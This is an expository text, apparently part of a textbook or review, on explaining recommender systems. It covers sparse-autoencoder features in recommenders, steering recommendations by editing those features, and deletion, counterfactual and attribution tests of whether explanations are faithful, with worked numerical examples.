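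Two students could appear close together on the map and still get different suggestions. Suppose their hidden states differ only in one number, by 0.5. If the linguistics course has a weight of 3 on that number, its score differs by 1.5 between them. The probability of linguistics relative to a course with no weight on that number is then about 4.5 times as high for one student as for the other, since exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5. Students can also be far apart on the map because of numbers that barely affect the courses they are likely to see.

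The map matches the recommendations more closely in CourseQ, which ranks courses by their distance from the student's interests in the topic space. A highlighted course may still look far from others the student likes, because the ranking uses the original distances, which the two-dimensional map distorts. MovieLandscape shows users that the system predicts a high rating for a film, but not which of their past ratings led to that prediction.

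## Concepts extracted with sparse autoencoders

A map shows which users a network represents in similar ways, but not what it has learned about them. Sparse autoencoders break a hidden state into features. Some features match ideas people recognise, such as horror films or anime, even though training uses no labels. Researchers can also change a feature to see whether the recommendations change.

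### Why single numbers rarely match single ideas

A recommender with 64 numbers in its hidden state may have to represent hundreds of tastes, so it can't use a separate number for each one. It can represent each taste as a direction instead, but the directions then have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, show how it could arise. They assume that each person's behaviour mixes a few types, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and that a user's embedding averages the embeddings of the items that person chose. On average, this gives

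user embedding ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where d₁ is the average embedding of the items that go with the first type, and w₁ is that type's share of the person's behaviour. Types that buy similar things, such as coffee connoisseurs and home baristas, have similar directions. For transformers the formula is only a plausible approximation, which the researchers went on to test.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the network represents three genres, with horror at (1, 0), comedy at (−0.5, 0.87) and westerns at (−0.5, −0.87). A user whose taste for comedy has a strength of 0.8 is at (−0.4, 0.69), and an equally keen fan of westerns is at (−0.4, −0.69). The first number is −0.4 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. It also rises with a taste for horror, so no single genre would be a correct label for it.

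### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers usually train on the hidden states of a finished recommender. Its encoder turns a hidden state, x, into a list of feature activations, h, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′h + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W′ is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction, x̂. There are usually far more features than numbers in x. Training minimises

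loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ h_j

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

In the example with three genres, let the rows of W and the columns of W′ be the three directions, and let b and b′ be zero. For the comedy fan, Wx is (−0.4, 0.8, −0.4), so the activations are 0 for horror, 0.8 for comedy and 0 for westerns. The decoder multiplies the comedy direction by 0.8 and recovers the original state. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.08.

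A user with a strength of 1 for both horror and comedy is at (0.5, 0.87). The activations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The correct features are active, but the encoder underestimates both tastes because the two directions partly cancel. The reconstruction is therefore (0.25, 0.43), and the loss is 0.25 for the error plus 0.1 for the activations. Training would adjust W and b to reduce such losses across all users, but some error normally remains.

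### Genres, anime and Star Wars

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) applied the method to transformers that predict the next film or song in a person's history. They used film data from MovieLens and listening histories from Music4All. The recommenders learned only from the order of the items, without titles, genres or descriptions. The researchers trained each recommender on 60% of the training users and the autoencoder on hidden states from the other 40%. The hidden state had 64 numbers and the autoencoder had 2,048 features.

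To measure how readable the features were, they correlated each feature's activation on an item with whether the item belonged to a given genre. They then averaged the correlations of the best feature for each genre, and did the same with the 64 original numbers.

| Recommender and data | Best original numbers | Best features |
|---|---|---|
| GPTRec, films | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| BERT4Rec, films | 0.14 | 0.29 |
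| GPTRec, music | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The comparison favours the autoencoder somewhat, because it takes the best of 2,048 candidates instead of the best of 64. But the score stayed about the same for any number of features above 256, so having more candidates probably doesn't explain most of the gain. The average covers only the best feature for each of 19 film genres, which leaves about 2,000 features unexamined.

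Results for GPTRec varied widely by genre. The best horror feature had a correlation of 0.71 and was active on 89% of the horror films in people's histories. The best crime feature had a correlation of 0.29 and was active on only 34% of crime films. Broad genres such as drama, action and adventure also did poorly. In music, the correlation was 0.88 for Korean pop but only 0.23 for ordinary pop, which one of the original numbers matched much better. Klenitskiy and colleagues suggest that pop is so broad that each feature captures only part of it.

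Other features matched ideas that are missing from the genre list. One was active on Japanese anime but mostly inactive on animation in other languages. Another matched *Star Wars*. In the 100 histories where it was most active, 69% of its activation fell on films with "Star Wars" in the title. Other features matched films from the 1980s and films in languages other than English. Features matched the most common directors and actors even better than they matched genres, with average correlations of 0.52 for directors and 0.51 for actors.

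The features are less convenient as a profile because too many are active at once. The table shows how the results for GPTRec on films changed as the researchers raised λ. NDCG, the ranking score introduced earlier, is measured here with the reconstruction in place of the original hidden state.

| λ | Features active at once | Variance reconstructed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | – | 0.100 |
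| 0.1 | 102.1 | 95.8% | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 29.0 | 85.0% | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 9.3 | 67.6% | 0.087 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 33.7% | 0.058 |

The researchers chose 0.1, where the features matched genres best. About 102 of the 2,048 features are then active at once, which is more than the 64 numbers they replace. A profile with 102 entries is too long for most users to read. Nine entries would be manageable, but the recommendations would be 13% less accurate by this measure.

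Other designs need fewer active features. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) placed a sparse autoencoder inside ELSA, a simple linear recommender. This autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, rather than relying on the penalty alone. On films, the system kept 87% of its original NDCG with eight active features and 94% with 32. Training the autoencoder to match the angle of each user's embedding raised the 94% to 97%. The same change badly hurt the performance of MultVAE, a recommender whose embeddings depend on distance as well as angle.

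### Changing a feature to change the recommendations

To test whether a feature affects the recommendations, Klenitskiy and colleagues encode the hidden state, set the feature to a chosen value, decode the result and let the recommender continue with it. In the example with three genres, setting horror to 1 for the comedy fan moves the hidden state from (−0.4, 0.69) to (0.6, 0.69). If a horror film's vector is (0.9, 0.1) and its score is the dot product of the two vectors, the score rises from −0.29 to 0.61. In a real transformer, later layers process the new state before the model ranks the items.

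One user's recommendations were mainly action films and thrillers. Setting the science-fiction feature to 2 added several science-fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the whole list with them. Many of the new films were also action films or thrillers, so the user's other tastes still affected the list. Another user's list was entirely science fiction. Setting the feature to 0 removed only some of the films, and removing the rest required a value of −2. Activations are never negative in normal use, so this value put the network in a state that the autoencoder could not have produced by itself.

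The researchers repeated the test across all test users with features for action, children's films, fantasy, science fiction and westerns. As the value of each feature increased, its genre's share of the top ten rose steadily from nearly zero to very high. Related genres often rose too. For example, raising the fantasy feature brought in more adventure films.

At values between −2 and 2, accuracy and the variety of films recommended across users mostly fell by less than 10%. At values above 5 or below −5, both could fall sharply. Accuracy was measured by predicting what people watched next, and none of those people had asked for a change of genre. Someone who wants more science fiction might be happy with a list that is less accurate by this measure.

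Klenitskiy and colleagues also used genre labels to train a linear probe for each genre on the same hidden states. The probes matched the genres much more closely than the autoencoder's features did, with an average correlation of about 0.7. However, pushing the hidden state along the probes' directions changed the recommendations only about as much as changing the features did. The features did worse for children's films and better for westerns. A designer who only wants a control for each listed genre could use probes, which are simpler. The autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to label, such as anime.

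Spišák and colleagues steer by mixing a feature into the user's profile. They scale the activations to add up to 1 and then calculate

new profile = (1 − α) × old profile + α × chosen feature

where the chosen feature has an activation of 1. If a profile is 0.6 musicals and 0.4 film noir, adding "love story" with α = 0.15 gives 0.51 musicals, 0.34 film noir and 0.15 love story. For one fan of classic Hollywood, this brought up *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*. The method worked less well on MultVAE. When the researchers chose the feature that best represented each tag, it failed completely, because many different tags led to the same few features.

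Such controls can also serve people other than the user. *Star Wars* fans might want a control for *Star Wars*, but an editor could raise the same feature for everyone. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) changes features to counter popularity bias, recommenders' tendency to favour already popular items. Arviv and colleagues promoted Bob Dylan by raising one feature in his embedding, which moved him into the top thirty for listeners of metal, contemporary pop and electronic music who had shown no interest in him.

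### Preserving predictions as well as numbers

An autoencoder can rebuild an embedding accurately and still change the ranking. Suppose a user is at (1, 0), film A at (0.50, 0.20) and film B at (0.45, 0.90). The dot-product scores are 0.50 and 0.45, so A comes first. Rebuilding A as (0.50, 0.10) doesn't change its score for this user, but rebuilding it as (0.40, 0.20) lowers the score to 0.40 and puts B first. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases, so the ordinary loss doesn't distinguish between them.

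Arviv and colleagues added a term to the loss for this reason:

reconstruction loss = α × embedding error + β × prediction error

The prediction error is the average squared difference between the recommender's scores before and after reconstruction, over a random sample of users and items. In the example, it is 0 for the first reconstruction and 0.01 for the second. The recommender stays fixed. Without the new term, the top thirty recommendations matched the original ones poorly. They matched better as β increased, but the features were most coherent at intermediate values of β.

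They measured readability by purity, the share of a feature's most strongly activating items that fit its name. With matrix factorization on films, all of the top 50 items for the horror and comedy features fitted, but only 52% of those for the crime feature did. Klenitskiy and colleagues also found horror easy and crime hard, although the recommenders were very different. Perhaps people who watch horror films tend to watch many of them, while crime films appeal to a more varied audience.

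A feature can have high purity and still miss most of a genre. If a feature was active on 50 horror films and no others, it would score 100% even if the catalogue contained hundreds more horror films, and a user who turned it down would still see most of them. Klenitskiy and colleagues also report the share of horror films on which a feature is active, which would be low in this case.

### Keeping broad ideas in one piece

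Adding more features can break up a useful one. A feature for women's clothing may give way to separate features for dresses, shoes and lingerie, after which no single feature stands for the whole category. Matryoshka autoencoders, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, are meant to prevent this. They require the first few features to rebuild the embedding without help from the others:

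loss = Σ_m α_m ‖x − x̂^(m)‖² + λ Σ h_j

where x̂^(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features only. The early features have to cover as much as possible, so they should represent broad ideas, and later ones can add detail.

In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a nested sparse autoencoder with 50 features on 20-dimensional embeddings of Amazon Fashion products, with a separate reconstruction after every fifth feature. It preserved the original recommender's ranking about as well as a plain sparse autoencoder, and for 20 sampled users, the top-ten lists from the two autoencoders shared 87.5% of their items on average. But the researchers report coherence scores only for the nested version, so the study doesn't establish that nesting made the features easier to interpret.

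A language model gave the first 22 features broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which describe nearly everything in the shop. Later features had more specific labels, including types of footwear and women's clothing.

Alfasi and colleagues then picked six features connected with women's products and multiplied their activations by 1.5 or 0.5 for 50 users. On average, women's products made up 53% of the top 50 recommendations at first, 54% after the increase and 52% after the decrease. Each change amounts to about half a product per list, which a shopper would be unlikely to notice. Much larger multipliers shifted the lists further in the expected direction, and the researchers describe the six features as a controllable axis. They don't report the effect of changing six randomly chosen features, which would help to show whether the small shift was specific to these six.

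### Features taken from reviews

Sparse autoencoders can also extract features from text instead of the recommender's hidden state. *SAERec* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on embeddings of product reviews and descriptions. The autoencoder for beauty products had 16,384 features, of which ten could be active for any one text. A language model named the features and discarded those that didn't seem to describe a reason for buying something. For each user, the system picked the five remaining features closest to an embedding of their purchase history and five that were common across users, then fed them into the recommender.

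This improved accuracy. On each of four datasets, the share of users whose next item appeared in the top ten recommendations was 6% to 11% higher, in relative terms, than with the strongest competing system. The autoencoder contributed part of the gain. When the researchers replaced it with ordinary clustering of the reviews, the share of users whose next beauty product appeared in the top twenty fell from 14.3% to 13.5%.

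The recommender takes the features as input, but another branch of the network processes the purchase history directly, so a recommendation may depend little on the features displayed. Xia and colleagues tested the features' influence by giving more weight to those related to skin care. The number of skin-care items in the recommendations rose from 6,819 to 7,011, or about 3%. The same test with tools and accessories produced a rise of 10%.

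### How features get their names

An autoencoder's features are numbered and have to be named, which can be done using known attributes of the items. Klenitskiy and colleagues matched each genre to the feature that correlated with it most strongly, a method that always produces a match, even if it is a poor one. For BERT4Rec, the best feature for westerns had a correlation of only 0.16. Raising this feature barely changed the number of westerns recommended but greatly increased the number of war films. The researchers concluded that it was a war feature and that the autoencoder had learned nothing useful for westerns. A user who raised a control labelled "Western" would have discovered the error only after being recommended war films.

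Spišák and colleagues matched features to tags written by MovieLens users, and had to choose how to define a match. The feature most unique to "love story" may be active on only a few love stories, while the one that best represents the tag may also be active on other films. In ELSA, steering with the most representative feature worked better than steering with the most unique one. The clearest matches were for people and characters, such as Quentin Tarantino and James Bond. "Boring" had one of the least distinctive patterns, presumably because viewers find very different films boring.

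The other approach is to show examples to a language model and ask what they have in common. Kozaczuk and colleagues show it the histories of users for whom a feature is active and of others for whom it isn't. The model returns a name, a description and a confidence score, and the researchers use only names that score at least 0.6. Low scores often mean that the examples don't contain the relevant information, just as course descriptions may not mention a light workload.

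A language model can also give a coherent name to a feature whose top words are mixed. One feature in SAERec is named "Hair care and styling", and its top words are "headband, badger, plump, mechanical, phenoxyethanol, matrix, clipper, haircolor, hairdresser, extent". The name fits about half of them. "Badger" might refer to a shaving brush and phenoxyethanol is a preservative, but a user who saw only the name would not know that the feature was so mixed.

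Different checks on a feature's name can disagree. In the fashion study, the language model labelled feature N3 as women's apparel, and the researchers included it in their gender experiment. Yet N3 had one of the lowest coherence scores of all 50 features, which means the products it was most active on were far apart in the recommender's space. Alfasi and colleagues point out that a name and a coherence score measure different things. Products that people easily recognise as one category may be only loosely grouped in the recommender's space.

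Even an accurate name for a feature may be unsuitable to show to users. When Kozaczuk and colleagues looked for the features that best described people who watch the *Jurassic Park* films, the list included "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster" and "1990s low-quality mainstream comedy".

Naming features also makes it easier to search for people. In a test on shopping data, Kozaczuk and colleagues searched for new parents and people who had recently moved house. Users near the top of the results were on average 5.3 times as likely as others in the data to have reported the event in a survey. The researchers warn that this makes sensitive facts easier to infer from embeddings. They add that a company could use the same names to find and remove the features that reveal such facts.

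### Can the features explain a recommendation?

Researchers can directly test whether a feature affects recommendations by changing it and rerunning the recommender. This gives these features an advantage over keyword outputs, which can change while the recommendations stay the same. The test showed that the "Western" label was false and that the gender features had little influence at moderate settings.

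A feature that changes recommendations when raised doesn't necessarily explain any particular recommendation. Raising the science-fiction feature to 5 shows what the network does in a state that almost never occurs in the data. To learn why a film is on someone's list, a researcher would have to start from that person's actual hidden state and remove the feature, a kind of deletion test. For the user whose list was all science fiction, setting the feature to zero left some of the films in place. Other parts of the hidden state must also have favoured those films, so "because you like science fiction", based on this feature alone, would have been an incomplete explanation.

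Reconstruction error adds to the uncertainty. At the setting that Klenitskiy and colleagues chose, the features miss about 4% of the variance in the hidden state, and the missing part can still affect the original recommender. Replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction also changes some recommendations, even when no feature is edited. A fair test should compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, or add the missing part back after the edit.

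Features can also vary from one training run to the next. Klenitskiy and colleagues averaged five runs for each configuration because the match between features and genres fluctuated. This variation would be a problem for a service that let people save their settings. If someone turned down a horror feature and the company then retrained the autoencoder, the new version might have two horror features or a less accurate one, and the company would have to work out how to carry the setting over.

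Feature splitting causes a similar problem within a single run. Besides the feature for the whole *Star Wars* series, Klenitskiy and colleagues found one that was active almost only on Episode I and another almost only on Episode IV. A user who turned off the series feature might leave the other two on.

Kozaczuk and colleagues measured splitting with invented shoppers whose mixture of 75 types they knew. A language model wrote purchase histories for 100,000 of these shoppers, and the researchers used an autoencoder with 300 features to try to recover the types. In embeddings of 128 numbers, a typical feature had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the type it matched best. Merging features that pointed in similar directions raised this to about 0.70. When the researchers trained a transformer on the same histories, the autoencoder found directions close to 73 of the 75 types. This is good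 evidence that the method can work when people mix a limited number of types, but real tastes may not fit that pattern.

They also responded to a recent criticism of sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues had found that autoencoders with random, frozen directions can do as well as fully trained ones on language models, which suggests that training contributes little to some impressive features. In the experiment with invented shoppers, a mostly frozen autoencoder matched a fully trained one only when it had many times more features than the embedding had numbers.

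K-means, a simpler method, sometimes does nearly as well as the autoencoder. It groups similar users and describes each person by closeness to the centres of the groups. On MovieLens, Kozaczuk and colleagues found the two about equally good at finding the audience for a written query, with no significant difference in how they ranked users. The autoencoder's features covered 98% of the relevant users, against 81% to 85% for K-means, and were less repetitive. For the *Jurassic Park* audience, for example, all five of the top K-means features were varieties of comedy.

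None of these studies tested the features with the people who receive the recommendations, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Spišák and colleagues imagine a control panel on which users could turn up "love story" for a date, but they tested it only on recorded histories. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had users of a recommender read or adjust features from a sparse autoencoder. It is therefore unknown whether people would understand the names, find the feature they want among hundreds, or like the results.

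Tests of other controls suggest that the last question needs to be measured separately. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets people steer film recommendations with written requests and doesn't use a sparse autoencoder. In a study, users of Letterboxd, a film-reviewing site, found it easier to control than a comparison system and were more satisfied with its recommendations (5.7 against 4.9), but they didn't mark significantly more of the recommended films as interesting.

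## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Users can judge whether an explanation is clear or convincing, but not whether it accurately describes the recommender. In Wardatzky and colleagues' study, people gave the highest ratings to reasons from a language model that had no information about the recommender. Testing faithfulness requires changing what the recommender uses and seeing whether the recommendation responds as the explanation implies.

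### Deleting the reasons

Suppose a service gives a film a score of 0.80 and tells the user, "because you watched A and B". A tester deletes A and B from the user's history and reruns the recommender, and the score falls by 0.05, to 0.75. The tester then restores them and deletes C and D, which the explanation didn't mention, and the score falls by 0.30, to 0.50. A and B contributed a little to the score, but the explanation left out two films that mattered more.

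Without the second deletion, the tester might have taken the drop to 0.75 as confirmation, although deleting almost any two films could change a score slightly. Comparing against a single uncited pair may also be unfair, because the tester could happen to pick the two most influential films in the history. A better test is to delete many random pairs and count how often they lower the score by more than the cited pair does.

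Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, divide the new score by the old one. This gives 0.94 for the cited pair above and 0.63 for the uncited pair, where a lower ratio indicates a more faithful explanation. They also run the test in reverse, keeping only the cited items. As a third measure, they check whether the recommended item stays near the top of the list, since a lower score won't change the ranking if every other film's score falls too.

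A small drop in the score doesn't always mean that the deleted film was irrelevant. If someone has watched three films from the same series, deleting one may hardly change the score because the other two carry the same information. The reverse test, which keeps only two or three films, can catch this, but such a short history may be unlike the histories the recommender was trained on.

The deletion test would also work on AskOski. When its skill list connects a recommended course to linear regression, a researcher could remove the past courses that covered linear regression, rerun PLAN-BERT, and compare the result with the result of removing other courses.

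*Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that its test scores correlated closely with human judgments in a user study (N = 400). But people also rated Wardatzky and colleagues' invented reasons highly, so a designer can't count on human judgments to agree with such tests.

### Without these films, something else

A counterfactual explanation is a small set of the user's past actions without which the system would have recommended something else. It is unusually easy to test, because removing those actions should change the recommendation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) introduced ACCENT, a method for finding such sets. According to one of its explanations, the system would have recommended *Donnie Brasco* instead of *The Silence of the Lambs* if the user hadn't watched *Contact* and *Fargo*.

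ACCENT estimates how removing each film from the training data would change the scores of the recommended film and a possible replacement. Suppose the recommended film leads by 0.10.

| Film removed | Change for the recommended film | Change for the replacement | Lead shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.05 | +0.01 | 0.06 |
| C | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

Removing film A lowers the recommended film's score the most, but it lowers the replacement's score almost as much. ACCENT would select B and C, because removing both reduces the recommended film's lead by 0.11, which is enough to reverse the order. It repeats the calculation for other replacements from the top of the list and keeps the smallest set of films it finds.

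These changes are only estimates, so Tran and colleagues retrained the recommenders without the named films for each of 452 users. With replacements drawn from the top five, the predicted film replaced the original recommendation in 57% of cases for one recommender and 82% for another. The sets of removed films averaged 4.7 and 2.8 films, respectively. More than four in ten of the first recommender's explanations were therefore wrong about what would have happened, and the typical error in its estimated effects (0.36) was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the true effects (0.34).

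Attention weights, which some neural networks use to decide how much each past item counts, were a worse guide. For the second recommender, choosing films by attention alone succeeded in 73% of cases and needed 9.4 films. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) found that ACCENT's step-by-step search may produce shorter explanations but with more errors.

Retraining the model without those films shows what the system would have recommended if it had never learned from them, while rerunning the existing model shows how its recommendations change when only the user's history changes. A user who deletes two films tonight will probably see the effect of rerunning first, and the effect of retraining only after the company next trains its model.

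LXR, which Gurevitch and colleagues described in 2025, trains a separate network to explain recommendations while leaving the recommender unchanged, which avoids a new search for every explanation. The network takes a user's history and a recommended item, and gives each past item a score between 0 and 1. Training rewards it for finding items whose removal pushes the recommendation down the list, and penalises it for spreading importance over too many items.

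*Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina et al., 2026) adapted LXR to explain why one item ranks above another. For an invented user, the adapted method attributed *Alien*'s place above *Braveheart* to *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*, and removing these three films from the user's history reversed the order. Other science-fiction films in the history, such as *Apollo 13* and *Mission to Mars*, got much lower importance scores, so "because you like science fiction" would have been a poor explanation.

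Most pairs needed far more than three films. For matrix factorization on MovieLens, the new method found a reversal for 80% of users, removing an average of 24 films. The best earlier method in the comparison, plain LXR, found one for 72% of users, removing an average of 33. On music data, the new method found one for 81% of users, removing an average of seven items. These averages leave out users for whom the method found no reversal. The search could also delete a user's whole history, so some explanations may include nearly everything in it.

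Many of the sets also depended on very popular items. When Varasteh and colleagues trained the explainer on histories without the most popular 15% of items, the share of users for whom it could find an explanation fell from 87% to 24% for matrix factorization on the music data. Most people would learn little from being told that their recommendations would be different if they had never seen *Star Wars* or *Titanic*, even if that is true. The researchers haven't yet tested the explanations on users.

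### Dividing a score among past choices

Attribution methods give every item in the history a share of the score. Path integration does this by moving gradually from a baseline history, z, to the user's real history, x, while measuring how sensitive the score is to each item:

contribution of item i = (x_i − z_i) × average sensitivity to item i along the path

Suppose a and b are 1 if the user has watched films A and B and 0 otherwise, and the score is 0.2a + 0.6ab. The path runs in a straight line from an empty history to one containing both films. Halfway along, a and b are both 0.5, so the sensitivity to A is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the sensitivity to B is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Both sensitivities rise linearly along the path, so these midpoint values are their averages. The contributions are therefore 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, which add up to the full score of 0.8.

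Deletion instead attributes 0.80 to A and 0.60 to B, because the score falls to 0 without A and to 0.20 without B. These add up to more than the full score of 0.80 because each deletion removes the entire joint effect of 0.6, which path integration had divided equally between the two films.

With an empty baseline, a film that the user hasn't watched is 0 at both ends of the path, so its contribution is always zero, even though the recommender may have learned something from its absence. Barkan and colleagues' method, SPINRec, uses other people's histories as baselines instead. It calculates one explanation from each baseline, tests them all on the recommender and keeps the most faithful. The gains levelled off at about ten baselines.

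The table shows how often a user's top recommendation stayed in the top five after the researchers deleted the four films that a method ranked as most important. Lower rates are better. The data come from MovieLens, and the two neural recommenders are a variational autoencoder (VAE) and neural collaborative filtering (NCF).

| How the method chose four films | Matrix factorization | VAE | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|
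| Similarity to the recommended film | 94.5% | 90.6% | 76.2% |
| ACCENT | 97.7% | 94.8% | 87.1% |
| LXR | 93.3% | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| Path integration from one baseline | 91.6% | 77.0% | 70.5% |
| SPINRec | 91.1% | 68.7% | 63.7% |

SPINRec did best on all three, partly because it tries several explanations on the recommender before choosing one. This is legitimate because the chosen explanation does fit the model's behaviour better, but the other methods might also improve if they could keep the best of ten attempts. Even removing the four films SPINRec chose was usually not enough to displace the top recommendation. For matrix factorization, it stayed in the top five for nine users in ten. An explanation that credits a recommendation to four films will therefore often leave out much of what supports it.

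The extra attempts take computing time. With ten baselines, 50 steps along each path and ten reruns to test each explanation, explaining a single recommendation would need 600 calculations with the model. Barkan and colleagues point out that these can run in parallel, and that LXR is faster once trained.

Some recommenders are simple enough to break down exactly. LightGCN starts with an embedding for every user and item and repeatedly combines each one with those of its neighbours in the network of past interactions. Every step is linear, so the final score is a sum of contributions from these starting embeddings. Johnson and Cohen (2026), in *xLightGCN*, keep the largest contributors, recalculate the score from them alone, and measure how much of it they reproduce:

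fidelity = 1 − |original score − recalculated score| / |original score|

In one example, the original score was 1.91 and the selected users and items gave 1.33, so the fidelity was 0.69. A service could show this figure beside the explanation to warn readers that about a third of the score was missing from it. But fidelity can be high even when the explanation omits large contributions, because opposite ones, such as +0.9 and −0.9, cancel out. The method also works only for recommenders with this linear structure.

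### When the ranking of methods depends on the test

Researchers have compared these methods inconsistently. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, re-tested eleven of them on six recommenders and three datasets. They note that the original evaluations of LXR measured its effectiveness and computing time, but not how many items it needed. The original evaluation of ACCENT counted items but didn't report computing time. Most earlier work also explained one recommendation at a time, whereas users see a list.

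The next table shows some of their results on MovieLens. The first three methods explain matrix factorization by changing one user's history. The others explain LightGCN and can change other users' interactions. Success means the recommended film left the top five.

| Method | Success | Average changes | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 11% | 9.0 | 0.31 |
| ACCENT | 15% | 1.0 | 0.30 |
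| LXR | 76% | 10.8 | 0.002, after training |
| UNR-Explainer | 13% | 1.2 | 29 |
| GREASE | 12% | 33.8 | 98 |
| CF² | 54% | 66,373 | 163 |
| C2Explainer | 93% | 221,161 | 167 |

C2Explainer had the highest success rate, but it changed a number of interactions equal to more than a third of the dataset's total. Such a large change would be expected to alter the recommendation, so it explains little about why the item was recommended. On a larger music dataset, CF² took nearly 16 minutes per explanation, and several other methods ran out of memory.

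LXR has a large lead over ACCENT here, but it also removed about eleven films where ACCENT removed one. When Barkan and colleagues let each method remove four films, the lead was much smaller: LXR dislodged 6.7% of top recommendations from matrix factorization and ACCENT dislodged 2.3%. The two studies also differ in which recommendations they tried to dislodge. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over all five places on the list, and found that films lower down are generally easier to dislodge.

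ACCENT's 15% isn't comparable with its original 57% and 82% either, because the tests differed. Tran and colleagues retrained the model and checked whether a particular film now ranked first, while Nguyen and colleagues did not retrain it and required the recommended film to drop out of the top five.

A method can also work on one dataset and fail on another. Nguyen and colleagues removed each user's items in ten steps, first from most to least important and then in the opposite order. With a good method, the recommended item should disappear much sooner when the most important items are removed first. With ACCENT's ordering on MovieLens, the recommended item was in the top three for 19% of the steps when the most important items were removed first and 54% when they were removed last. On a small set of fashion purchases, the figures were 14.9% and 14.5%, so ACCENT's ordering was no better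 than its reverse. LXR did well on that dataset with matrix factorization and the VAE, but a simpler method called LIME-RS clearly beat it on a third type of recommender. A company would therefore have to test an explanation method on its own recommender.

### Fluent sentences and true ones

Recommenders that generate prose explanations need another check, because an explanation can be wrong about the product as well as about the model. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six such systems on products from Amazon. They had a language model break each customer's review into short statements, such as "the material feels cheap" or "it runs true to size". A second language model then compared these with the statements in the generated explanation.

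Precision is the share of an explanation's statements that the review supports, and recall is the share of the review's statements that the explanation covers. If an explanation makes four statements and the review supports one, its precision is 25%. The systems' average precision ranged from 4% to 33% and recall from 0.3% to 30%, but they scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. A sentence that praises a sweater's soft material can look very similar to one that complains about its cheap material.

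The test compares an explanation with the review the customer wrote after buying the product. An explanation could correctly praise the zip on a jacket and still fail because the customer didn't mention it, so low precision doesn't mean that the unmatched statements were all false. The test also doesn't use the model that ranks the products, so an explanation could match the review perfectly and have nothing to do with why the item was recommended.

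An explanation can also describe an item accurately but not match the user's tastes. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, imagine someone who likes warm, light-hearted films and is recommended a prison drama. The film has themes of hope and redemption, but the explanation praises its realistic depiction of suffering, which this person usually avoids. To measure such errors, their software extracts the features an explanation mentions and checks whether each one is the same as, or close in meaning to, something the user has praised in reviews.

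For books, G-Refer, which looks up facts before writing, mentioned features the book didn't have 11% of the time, but 46% of the features it mentioned didn't fit the user. Wang and Liu's own system, PURE, first filters the facts by the user's preferences. It reduced these figures to 10% and 17%, and took an average of 1.6 seconds per explanation, compared with 2.0 for G-Refer. When 15 graduate students chose the better-fitting explanation, their majority choice matched the automatic measure in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the dataset.

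Wang and Liu count agreement with the user's preferences as part of faithfulness, but this agreement can conflict with faithfulness to the model. Suppose the recommender chose the prison drama because it had wrongly inferred a taste for grim realism. An explanation that mentioned the suffering would score badly on Wang and Liu's measure, and one about hope and redemption would score well, even though only the first would reveal the mistake. The first kind would be more useful to Jane, who wanted to know why her newspaper offered her a Flipper story, at least if she could then correct the error.

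### Testing a platform from outside

Most of these tests require access to the recommender. An outsider can't delete part of someone's history and rerun TikTok's model, but can check the reasons in its "why this video" panel by creating accounts and controlling what they do. If the panel lists comments on similar videos as a reason, but the account has never commented, that reason is false.

This only catches reasons that contradict the account's behaviour. The panel may correctly say that an account has liked cooking videos, even if the platform showed the video for another reason. An auditor could test for this by running two groups of accounts that behave identically, except that one group likes cooking videos, and comparing how many such videos each group receives. Each group would need many accounts, since two identical accounts may get different videos by chance. The comparison would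 show only whether likes affect the feed in general, not why a particular video appeared. A reason such as "this video is popular in your country" is even harder to test, because the auditor can't easily change a video's popularity.

### What an evaluator has to decide first

Different tests of faithfulness can give opposite results for the same explanations, even when each test is applied correctly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common criteria with a small numerical example. Adapted to recommendation, the example involves a user who has watched four films, A, B, C and D, with the scores rescaled so that the recommended film starts at 1.00. Deleting A alone lowers the score by 0.60, B by 0.15, C by 0.10 and D by 0.05. Each of three explanations gives every watched film an importance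 value and cites the two with the highest values.

| Films cited | Error in predicting single deletions | Score with only these films | Score without these films |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.064 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| C and D | 0.070 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

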